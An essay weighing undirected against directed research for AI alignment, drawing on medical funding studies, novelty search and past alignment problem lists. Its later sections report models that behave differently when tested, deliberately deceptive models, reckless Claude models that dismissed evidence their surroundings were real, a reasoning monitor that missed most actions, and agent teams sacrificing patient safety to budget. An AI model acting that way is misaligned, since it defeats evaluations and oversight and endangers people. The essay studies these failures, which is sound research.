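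A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them, so he had not acted out of idle curiosity. Bau agreed, edited the essay to say more about Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun, and said nobody should spend all their days on "idle random musings".

Galileo had no practical goal, so his research was undirected by the usual definitions. But he did have a question, and his discovery bore on it, though the telescope did not help the glassmakers' customers who wanted to read. If this is typical, curious people tend to make progress on what they are curious about. Whether they help with alignment then depends on whether alignment requires an answer to their question. A researcher who asks how models represent beliefs might be working on such a question.

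Shimi illustrates the same point with the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama, whose friend Goro Shimura said he made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimi concludes that alignment researchers should make as many productive mistakes as they can. Given a deadline of 5 to 15 years, he thinks they should look for ways to speed up science and should not refuse to do fundamental work. But mistakes can be in the right direction only if the research already has a direction. For example, Shimi disagrees with how the Alignment Research Center framed the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, but he values the problem because it pushes people either to solve it or to explain why they can't.

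A comment on the post raised the fixed-goal objection and added that the relevant historical cases are ideas that looked bad but solved the problem they were meant to solve. But the discussion also supports the reply, because a commenter who wanted to generate valuable ideas didn't know what to aim for. Aiming for "a full alignment solution" seemed wrong to them because useful ideas often fail in some respects, and aiming for "wacky long-shots" seemed wrong too.

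### How good the researchers' guess has to be

The simple model can show how much ignorance the reply needs. Let *s* be the chance that directed researchers succeed by the deadline if they have chosen a subproblem whose solution is needed. They have chosen one with probability *p*, so directed research succeeds with probability *p* × *s*. If undirected research succeeds with probability *u*, directed research has the better chance when

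*p* > *u*/*s*

Suppose that researchers working on the right subproblem solve it at an average rate of 0.2 a year, so that *s* = 1 − exp(−0.2*T*). The value of *u* comes from the earlier example, where results take three years to become useful, and after that one that helps alignment turns up about once a decade. These numbers are all invented.

| Years to the deadline (*T*) | Undirected research succeeds (*u*) | Directed research succeeds if the target is right (*s*) | Directed research wins if *p* is above |
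|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93% | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 50% | 86% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 18% | 63% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 10% | 55% | 0.17 |

With five years left, directed research is still the better choice even if researchers are wrong about the target 70% of the time. Defenders of the serendipity argument therefore have to show that *p*, the probability that directed researchers have the right target, is below about 0.29, and uncertainty about the target is not enough to show this.

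A shorter deadline lowers the threshold because the lag takes up a larger share of the time available to undirected research. This assumes that directed research has no such lag. If it also took three years to become useful, the threshold at five years would be 0.55, and the reply would succeed in many more cases. People who think directed alignment research quickly produces working methods should therefore find the objection much more convincing than people who think it takes as long as other research.

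With thirty years left, the model seems to favour curiosity strongly, but it unfairly assumes that directed researchers stick to a single guess throughout. If they made a new, independent guess every five years, each with a one in five chance of being right, their chance of success would be 56% instead of 20%. That is still well below 93%, so with these numbers the reply is strong when the target is obscure and the deadline is far away.

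The model also assigns no value to work on the wrong subproblem, which people who think partial measures help would dispute. If a success on the wrong subproblem were worth 15% as much as one on the right subproblem, directed research would do better at five years whenever *p* was above 0.16.

Researchers can also spend time identifying the target before they work toward it. Suppose everyone does this for two years. With a five-year deadline, three years are left for directed work, and *s* falls from 63% to 45%. The delay is worthwhile only if it raises *p* by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 0.3 to 0.42. If *p* is already above 0.71, knowing the target better can't make up for the lost time, because *p* can't exceed 1. With a thirty-year deadline, a rise from 0.3 to 0.3004 would be enough.

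Clarifying the target first is most attractive when researchers are very confused but could quickly become less so. If *p* is 0.1 and the deadline is five years away, starting directed work at once succeeds 6% of the time, and undirected research succeeds 18% of the time. Spending two years on clarifying would raise the chance to 23% if it brought *p* to 0.5. But *p* would have to reach 0.4 for this plan to match undirected research, and badly confused researchers may not get that far in two years. In practice, some people can clarify the target while others work on the best current guess, so clarifying delays directed work less than this example assumes.

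### What an unknown target does for curiosity

The reply has a gap that the threshold can hide: an unknown target lowers *p* without raising *u*.

Suppose alignment needs the solution to one of a hundred candidate subproblems, and nobody can tell which. A team that picks one at random has a *p* of 0.01. Undirected researchers can't tell either, and their results are scattered over all hundred candidates and the rest of science. Their hit rate would be higher if many different discoveries could each solve alignment. But then the target would be *broad*, which is a different claim from its being unknown, and directed researchers would also find it easier to choose well.

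Not knowing what counts as success can even lower *u*, because a lucky result helps only if somebody recognises it. Kuhn notes that early writers on electricity almost never mentioned that chaff, once attracted to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. They thought the bounce was mechanical, but later scientists recognised it as electrical repulsion. If alignment researchers recognised only half of the undirected results that could help them, *u* at five years would drop from 18% to about 10%, and the threshold for *p* would fall to 0.15.

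Defenders can answer that a confused field needs scattered research. Curious people try many things, whereas a fund that demands a theory of change may send everyone to the same few fashionable subproblems. That danger is real, but a fund can also get variety by backing directed teams that disagree about the target. Shimi wants roughly this kind of variety, because no single researcher is good at finding every sort of evidence.

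Kuhn's history favours this second approach. The people who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Kuhn says someone exploring nature "casually or at random" might never have discovered it. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then did more than any other argument to make his theory the field's first paradigm. Kuhn calls the product of collecting facts with little guidance a "morass". The electricians had no practical goal, so their work was not directed research in the usual sense. But they had definite and conflicting ideas about what mattered, and a theory that could not explain all the known effects still led some of them to the right experiment.

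So the reply gives the most support to research that tries to find the target. The general theory of change for such research is that its results should change what other people work on. A researcher might try to define a term that everybody uses loosely, or to solve a problem that rival camps all consider acute. Kuhn thought paradigms win acceptance by solving such problems. A researcher might even try to prove that some form of alignment is impossible. One commenter on Shimi's post argued that at least a few people should attempt this, since the field could waste all its effort if everyone assumes the problem has a solution.

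A fund can ask for this kind of account without demanding false precision. In the discussion of the DeepMind team's plan, someone suggested that a project may go without a proxy task if the researcher can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway, but warned that such explanations are harder to get right and harder for others to check. People whose research is meant to clarify the target should often be able to meet this standard. Someone who studies an unrelated subject out of curiosity usually can't, and alignment researchers' confusion doesn't make that subject more likely to help them.

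## How often undirected research reaches a chosen target

Nobody has measured the hit rate *q* for alignment, but people have argued about much the same question in medicine since the 1940s. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is responsible for research on every disease, while patient groups often care about only one. As Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock*, Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the agency's new grants programme, wrote in 1946 that "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the research they branch from. A generation later, the campaigner Mary Lasker and others tried to split the National Cancer Institute off from the NIH because they were frustrated by the agency's inability to target specific problems. NIH spokesmen answered that cancer research benefits from research on other diseases.

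Lasker was in roughly the same position as an alignment fund, with one goal and little interest in research that led elsewhere. Neither side had much evidence beyond anecdotes. *Serendipity* (Sampat and Yaqub, 2015), a conference paper about NIH research, starts from the idea that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact". Economists have since tested parts of that hypothesis.

### What research on one disease does for another

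Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, linked NIH grants to the publications they supported, and those publications to the company patents that cite them, regardless of disease or time lag. They could not simply compare well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones, because the NIH may fund areas where discoveries are already likely.

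The economists got round this by using a quirk in the funding rules. A committee of specialists in one field, such as cell signalling, scores each application and ranks it against others in that field. The National Cancer Institute then gathers its applications from many such committees and funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Two research areas can therefore submit equally good applications and receive different amounts, depending on where the cutoff falls. The economists treated these differences in funding as close to random.

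An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.3 more company patents. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the money produced 1.20 patents mainly about the disease it was meant for and 1.89 mainly about other diseases. (These add up to more than 2.3 because they were estimated separately.) So about three-fifths of the patents were mainly about a different disease. One reason is that the NIH funds a lot of basic biology. The National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that turns out to matter for ageing.

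This is good evidence for the serendipity argument as it applies to a government. If the NIH judged cancer research only by its benefits for cancer, it would miss more than half of the total benefit.

For somebody who wants to cure one disease, the same figures are a reason to fund research on that disease. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, and the economists assigned each patent to one of them. If the 1.89 patents assigned outside the funded area were spread evenly over the other 26, each would get about 0.07. Money spent on the chosen disease would then produce more than sixteen times as many patents for it as the same money spent on another disease picked at random.

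Both sides of the old argument can be right. If every institute received an extra $10 million, 61% of each disease's new patents would still come from research on other diseases, simply because 26 budgets combined are bigger than one. A historian of any single disease would find that most of the useful work came from elsewhere, but a funder who cared only about that disease would still be wrong to send its money elsewhere.

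The even spread is only an assumption. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues) mapped 337,573 publications from grants for four diseases and found that spillovers varied in both frequency and direction. Research on a closely related disease presumably helps much more than average, and research on a distant one much less.

A patent also may not lead to a cure. The same $10 million produced only 0.05 to 0.08 patents linked to approved drugs or to candidates that had reached clinical trials.

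### Whether it helps to name a disease in advance

If researchers could foresee the uses of their work, projects that name a disease should lead to more useful results than projects that don't. Li, Azoulay and Sampat looked for this difference in 365,380 grants, almost all that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007 (*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, *Science*, 2017). They found that 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31% produced research that companies' patents later cited. 5% produced research cited by patents on marketed drugs.

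About half of the grants mentioned a disease in their summaries. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the grants that did and 30% of those that didn't. Grants that the NIH had solicited for particular problems led to patents about as often as grants for scientists' own ideas. Even among projects that named no disease, work on simple organisms led to patents almost as often as work on complex ones.

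Li and colleagues found that naming a disease made surprisingly little difference to whether research led to a patent, so a defender of curiosity can fairly say that asking alignment researchers for a theory of change may not make much difference either. But they counted a patent in any field of medicine as a success. A yeast study that led to a patent on a diabetes drug would count even if the funder had hoped for an asthma drug. The comparison therefore measures how productive undirected research is in general, not whether it reaches a chosen disease as often as research aimed at that disease.

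The scientists who named no disease still had some direction, because they had applied to a health agency whose institutes fund research that is potentially relevant to their missions. Some may also have had a disease in mind and left it out of the summary. Still, the comparison suggests that once a funder has chosen a broad field, a stated practical aim for each project adds less than one might expect.

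*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how far research projects depart from their original subjects. The NIH labels its grants with nearly 300 categories, such as diseases and research areas, and a typical grant has about six. Aslan and colleagues trained a program to assign the same categories to publications. They then compared 90,962 grants from 2008 to 2016 with the resulting publications, about 1.25 million grant-publication pairs.

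Medical research often departs partly from its grant's topics but seldom completely. In 70% of the pairs, the publication had at least one category that the grant lacked. Merging categories that mean nearly the same thing lowered this to 58%, and allowing for the program's mistakes lowered it to 55%. The publication had none of the grant's categories in only 13% of the pairs, or 11% with merged categories.

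These figures don't directly measure how often research reaches a chosen target. The average grant has six categories, so a publication has several chances to match one, and the 87% that matched overstates how often a project stays on any single topic. Matching a topic is also much easier than solving a problem. Aslan and colleagues point out that a category missing from the grant may not have surprised the scientists.

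Their comparison of different kinds of grant matters more for the dispute about theories of change. Publications from grants awarded under calls for research on a specified problem were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category. If requiring stated aims prevented many lucky discoveries, they should have been less likely to have one. Research under grants that named a disease did stray slightly less on average. Scientists with a stated aim evidently still notice other things, at least when their funder lets them publish what they find. This counts against the premise that stated aims and surprises are incompatible, but the comparison isn't an experiment, and calls may attract different scientists or larger projects in ways that the controls missed.

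### Why studies of past successes disagree

An older kind of study traces successful inventions back to the research behind them. The best-known examples reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began Project Hindsight, in which teams of specialists investigated 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. For each one, they looked for science and technology that an older system with a similar job had lacked, and traced it to "events" in which somebody had a new idea and tested it (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project HINDSIGHT*, 1969). They identified 710 events since the Second World War, 61% of which were aimed at the requirements of a specific system.

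In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson concluded that weapons had improved largely because many innovations worked together. They classed 91% of these innovations, or "events," as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of all events, about two, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, responded with a study called TRACES. TRACES classed about 70% of the events behind new civilian technologies as "non-mission" research, meaning research done to understand something, without special regard for its use.

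The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps also objected to Hindsight. They thought it wrong to apply lessons from weapons research to medicine. President Johnson was saying at the time that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". In 1976 they published a study of the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine. They picked out 529 key articles and classed 62% as basic research.

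| Study | What it traced | How far back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems and other military equipment | To 1945 | 0.3% of events came from undirected science |
| TRACES | New civilian technologies | No fixed limit | About 70% of events were non-mission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 62% of key articles were basic research |
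| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in the care of newborn babies | Four generations of citations, about 17 years | 2% to 21% of research was basic |

The usual explanation for the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES is the time window. Hindsight's final report says that some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. A study that goes back only about 20 years will miss much of that research.

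A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine compares the two studies, and its figures can be used to check this explanation. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the invention appeared, compared with 38% of the events in mission-oriented research, which aimed at a specific application. A 20-year window would therefore have caught only 30% of the non-mission events and 62% of the mission-oriented ones.

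Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission, and the window would leave 21 of those 70. If the other 30 followed the mission-oriented pattern, about 19 would remain, and the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%. If all 30 fell inside the window, the share would fall to 41%. Either figure is still more than a hundred times Hindsight's 0.3%, so the window explains only a small part of the difference.

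The choice of inventions and the definitions must explain most of the rest of the difference between the two studies, each of which reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they didn't count anything that both relied on, such as Newton's laws. TRACES looked at entirely new technologies. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, with less detailed rules than Hindsight's, and a strict reading of "for a specific application" would classify a lot of loosely practical research as non-mission.

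Hindsight counted all events equally, so its count is a poor measure of the value of basic research. One of its few events from basic science was the creation of the transistor, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, and this counted no more than an improved fuse would. Hindsight's final report warned readers not to infer anything from its findings about the worth of the whole base of scientific knowledge.

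Comroe and Dripps's 62% depends on an unusual definition. They called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a doctor who worked out how a drug lowers blood pressure in order to find a better drug would count. Their 41% figure is closer to a measure of undirected research. It is the share of key articles in which the scientists never suggested that their work had any bearing on a human disease. But it is based on what they wrote rather than why they did the work, and a biologist working out of curiosity may well have added a hopeful sentence about patients.

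Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies, and gave up. One advance was giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth, which helps the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time, but it became common practice only after a statistical analysis combined the results of several trials. By Comroe and Dripps's definition, the statistical method was therefore essential knowledge. Researchers who follow such links have to go beyond medicine into statistics and engineering, and they have no obvious place to stop.

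Grant and colleagues then used a more mechanical method. They collected articles about five advances from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of sources that these cited most often, and repeated the step until they had four generations of articles. Between 2% and 21% of the research behind each advance was basic. They rightly warned against reading too much into these figures. Scientists often stop citing a discovery once everyone knows it, so the method probably misses some of the most fundamental work.

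### Why successes cannot give a hit rate

A study of this kind measures what fraction of the results that helped with an invention came from undirected research. The hit rate *q* is the fraction of all useful undirected results that helped with that invention. Even a perfect study would not give *q* without a count of all the useful results of undirected research, including those that helped with something else.

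Comroe and Dripps's 62% comes to 328 basic articles for ten advances, or about 33 for each. That percentage doesn't depend on how many useful basic articles scientists published in the same period, but the hit rate does. If they had published 10,000, the hit rate for an average advance would be about 1 in 300, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if they had published 100,000.

The share of successes that came from basic research also depends on how much basic research there was. If 62% of all medical research had been basic, a 62% share of the successes would mean that basic research did no better or worse than the rest.

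Comroe and Dripps asked doctors to name the most important advances of the previous thirty years, so their list included only targets that research had reached and left out conditions that doctors still couldn't treat. Someone who picks a target in advance, as an alignment fund does, has no guarantee that research will reach it.

To estimate a hit rate, researchers have to start with the research and follow it forward. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that did this for 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Only five technologies came into licensed use, and one into wide use.

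These scientists had each named a use for their work, yet only about 1 in 20 of the promises led to a licensed treatment. This suggests that a theory of change is a poor predictor of success, but it doesn't show that research with no stated use does better, because the study did not cover such research. Basic findings with an author from industry were about ten times as likely as others to reach human experiments. Companies may have been good at picking promising work, but a discovery may also have fared better when someone who wanted the use was already involved.

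### Search that ignores its goal

The experiments most favourable to undirected research come from computer science, and they involve a target chosen in advance. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, a method that ignores the goal while searching for a solution. In their main test, a simulated robot has to find its way through a maze. The robot's controller is a small neural network, which an evolutionary algorithm improves by copying some controllers with random changes and discarding others.

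The ordinary way to do this is to copy the controllers whose robots finish closest to the exit. Novelty search works differently:

1. Run every controller in the maze and record where its robot ends up.
2. Measure how far this is from where the most similar robots ended up, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The average distance is the controller's novelty score.
3. Put unusually novel behaviour in the archive, so that repeating it later earns little.
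4. Copy the controllers with the highest scores, change them slightly and start again.

The experimenters check whether any robot has reached the exit, but a robot gets no credit for being near it.

This works because the mazes have dead ends close to the exit, and a robot on the correct route must at first move away from the exit. Rewarding closeness fills the population with robots stuck in a dead end, and the algorithm discards those that had started on the right path. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley's description of such an objective as "actively pointing the wrong way". Novelty search soon runs out of new places to go in the dead end, so robots that go elsewhere score higher.

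*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 100 runs of each method in an extremely hard maze. Rewarding robots for closeness to the exit never succeeded, and neither did rewarding them at random. Novelty search succeeded in 48 runs. Surprise search, a related method that rewards behaviour that departs from a prediction based on earlier behaviour, succeeded in 67. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated novelty search on mazes identical to Lehman and Stanley's and obtained competitive results with a method that never defines novelty. In that method, new behaviour is a by-product of how the experimenters set up the environment and its rewards.

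So undirected search can reach one chosen target more often than search that aims at it, even when everybody knows exactly what the target is. The critics therefore can't make their case by logic alone and must also give some reason to think that alignment is unlike these mazes.

One such reason is their size. Walls enclose the maze, and the experimenters describe each robot's behaviour by two numbers, the coordinates of its final position. If they divided the maze into 100 by 100 squares, a search that kept reaching new squares would arrive at the exit after at most 10,000 of them. With four such numbers, there would be 100 million combinations. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze without outer walls, where a robot can always do something new by wandering further into empty space, and both methods did badly. Science is similarly unbounded, since there is always another unexplored subject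 that has nothing to do with alignment.

The aimed search in these experiments is also very crude, because it judges progress by straight-line distance and can't detect when it is stuck. A human researcher with a map would walk away from the exit for as long as necessary while still aiming for it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* warns that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a path-planning problem. The random baseline failed, and novelty search depends on a record of what others have already tried, so even this evidence gives little support to curious researchers who ignore existing work.

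Stanley and Lehman turned the idea into a general thesis in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards an ambitious achievement seldom resemble it, so people who judge each step by how close it seems to the goal will reject the steps they need. They make an exception for modest goals, because the path to those is fairly clear. For ambitious goals, they recommend following what is interesting and collecting discoveries that may lead to others.

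On their account, though, people who explore this way can expect to find something valuable but can't choose what it will be, so they can't count on reaching any particular ambitious goal. For an alignment fund, this is close to the fixed-goal objection, although it also implies that directed researchers are less likely to succeed than they think.

### How much of this applies to alignment

The mazes are most relevant to how alignment researchers measure progress. A researcher training a model to give honest-looking answers may keep scoring better on a proxy task while moving towards a dead end, such as a model that has only learned to look honest to its testers. This risk is a reason to use several measures and to fund some people who distrust all of them. It doesn't justify dropping the target, since researchers can recognise a misleading measure only if they know what it was meant to measure.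 The success rates don't carry over to alignment research, because they depend on the maze.

Project Hindsight can't be used to calculate how often undirected research reaches a chosen target, but it does show what reaching one may involve. The investigators found 100 to 150 contributions since 1945 for most of the weapon systems they studied, and could have found more. If safe AI systems are similar, no single discovery will align them. Undirected research could then supply some of the discoveries needed, and someone trying to align AI would have to notice them and put them together.

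The medical grants are the best basis for guessing *q* because they let us follow research forward instead of tracing successes back. The hit formula needs only the average number of useful results before the deadline, which was 100 in the earlier example with five years left. The hit rate in that example, 1 in 500, can represent science as a whole, but undirected alignment researchers typically study language models or the theory of learning, which are much closer to the target.

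Estimates by Azoulay and colleagues suggest two other values. Research on one disease helped any given other disease in about 1 case in 43, assuming the benefits were spread evenly across the other diseases. AI research with some other purpose might help alignment about as often. Research that an institute funded under a disease's heading, much of it basic, helped that disease in about 39% of cases. Curiosity-driven research within alignment might come close to this rate, but the figure is probably too high, because the institutes select for relevance and some of their scientists do aim at the disease.

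The table also shows the result if only 3% of hits matter, which is roughly the share of the medical patents linked to a drug that had at least reached clinical trials.

| Where the undirected research takes place | Hit rate (*q*) | Chance of at least one hit in five years | Chance if only 3% of hits matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science at large | 1 in 500 | 18% | 0.6% |
| The same broad field, with another purpose | 1 in 43 | 90% | 7% |
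| Inside the subject | 39% | Almost 100% | 69% |

These figures are not forecasts, and a small programme of alignment research would produce far fewer than 100 useful results in the time available. Medicine also has a large industry that searches the literature for anything it can sell, whereas few people are looking for unnoticed solutions to alignment. But the rows differ so much that the fixed-goal objection can be very strong against undirected science in general and still be weak against curiosity-driven research within alignment.

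The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a hit. If a defender of the serendipity argument counts every modest insight and a critic counts only results that make a real difference, they could agree on all the evidence, yet the defender could conclude that undirected research in the same broad field is nearly certain to help and the critic that it is very unlikely to.

A funder can therefore raise *q* a great deal by choosing the field well. Li and colleagues found a small difference between grants with and without a named disease, which suggests that questioning each project about its purpose may add much less. But medical funders know which institute a disease belongs to. If alignment turns out to depend on a subject that nobody now connects with it, curious researchers in today's field are unknowingly in the middle or top row of the table.

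## Whether alignment's target is still unknown in 2026

The reply to the fixed-goal objection works only if directed researchers are bad at choosing subproblems. In the earlier model with five years left, directed work is the better choice unless *p* is below about 0.29, where *p* is the chance that they have chosen a subproblem that matters. Nobody can measure *p*, but alignment researchers have been publishing lists of important problems for a decade, and the older lists give some idea of how well they choose.

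### How the lists have changed

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
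- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in a socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has four headings: robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring, alignment (in the narrow sense of giving systems the right objectives), and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation.

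*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) is a more recent document of a different kind. It describes what Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has been doing, so a problem missing from it may just be one that other people work on.

In the table, "main" marks a top-level problem or area of work, "part" marks a topic within one, and a dash means the problem is not among the stated topics.

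| Problem | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Main | Part | – | – |
| Reward hacking | Main | Part | – | Part |
| Scalable oversight | Main | Part | Part | Main |
| Safe exploration | Main | – | – | – |
| Distributional shift | Main | Part | Part | – |
| Models that hide what they do | – | Part | Part | Main |
| Safety of groups of AI agents | – | – | Main | – |
| Keeping a model's written reasoning readable | – | – | Part | Main |

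Scalable oversight has lasted best, and safe exploration was the first to disappear as a separate topic. The last row is the clearest example of something nobody could have listed in 2016, because the systems of that time didn't reason in text. Today's models work through hard problems in a "chain of thought", ordinary text that people can read, and Shah and Farquhar's team puts a lot of effort into keeping it readable.

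Someone who picked one of the 2016 problems at random had a 40% chance of picking one that the Google DeepMind team still names ten years later. That is above 0.29, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. Two of the four people who wrote the 2021 list, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 one, so some of the continuity comes from the same people repeating their own views. A problem can also stay on lists without needing to be solved. And the lists favour problems that researchers already understood fairly well. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that were not speculative. We can't tell from lists made this way how many important problems nobody had thought of.

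A good choice of problem also doesn't guarantee a good method. In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues considered preventing side effects by penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. They considered measuring influence by "empowerment", roughly the amount of information that the robot's possible actions could carry about what happens next, but saw that this would not quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as one bit of empowerment, while a bystander who writes down everything the robot does would give the robot the maximum score. In the earlier model, a researcher working on this could have had a high *p* but a low *s*, the chance of solving a rightly chosen problem in time.

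### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when people are testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that advanced systems might learn to deceive their monitors, without any malice, because deception can help win human approval. They cited two precedents. Digital organisms in a computer simulation had evolved to detect when they were being observed, "play dead", and behave differently afterwards, and Volkswagen had built cars that evaded emissions monitors. They suggested that researchers deliberately plant hidden behaviour in models to test whether detection methods could find it.

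*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately made models deceptive. The deceptive strategies survived several kinds of further training, including training meant to provoke and correct bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, reports that researchers had theorised about evaluation awareness for years but hardly observed it before 2025.

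Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on existing tests for misaligned behaviour. When researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, the figure rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the suppression was only partial, or lower, because interfering with a model's internal workings may itself cause some bad behaviour. A developer who had never heard of evaluation awareness would have accepted the 0% as accurate.

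Critics of the serendipity argument can fairly count this as a success for foresight. Four years in advance, people thinking about how AI might go wrong had named the problem, proposed a cause and suggested a way to prepare. One of their precedents came from research on artificial evolution, so work with other aims did contribute, but it became a warning about AI because someone was looking for such warnings.

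Defenders can answer that the forecast left out a lot, including the direction of the effect. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini, Google's model, may behave worse when it recognises an evaluation, because it treats the evaluation as a test of strategic skill. This is the opposite of the standard worry, that models behave better in tests than in real use. Their team now builds some tests from real deployment situations, which makes tests harder to distinguish from real use.

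A researcher who proposed in 2021 to "detect models that behave differently when watched" would have been right about the target, but a detailed plan for detecting such models would have needed rewriting by 2026.

### What went wrong in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models were reckless (willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task) and that their reasoning was biased, because they tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real.

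Anthropic had described milder forms of both the recklessness and the biased reasoning before, and concluded that they were not a new kind of misalignment. The 2016 list supports that conclusion. Recklessness is a larger version of the problem of the robot and the vase. The biased reasoning looks partly like distributional shift. Many of Anthropic's training exercises are simulations, and the company thinks its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, two of the problems that seem to disappear from the table were still present in 2026, which means four of the original five were. But the categories are broad, and almost any failure in an unfamiliar setting could count as distributional shift.

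The familiar categories did not help Anthropic foresee the incidents. Its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would probably have missed the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

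Even with complete records, Anthropic found it hard to say what had happened. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had decided that they involved misalignment. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and in 2026 the company needed an answer to that question in order to classify an accident. This is probably the best recent evidence for the value of curiosity *within* alignment research.

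But part of the failure happened because Anthropic didn't use progress already made on the right subproblem, not because the target was unknown. It had early versions of training exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting this. It left them out of the final version of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

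All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and "not a new kind of misalignment" is a convenient finding for the company. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to investigate.

A second piece of evidence from 2026 is *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each. Meeting the safety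 target would therefore have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between that target and the budget.

Teams tended to choose savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across all models, the single-agent advantage fell from 24 points to 4 when the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

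Anwar and colleagues identified the general problem in 2024, but nobody could predict its size. One of their 18 challenges was that the safety of single agents does not assure the safety of several. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. The study used only Claude models and tasks with impossible goals, so it is weak evidence of how often teams go wrong in ordinary work.

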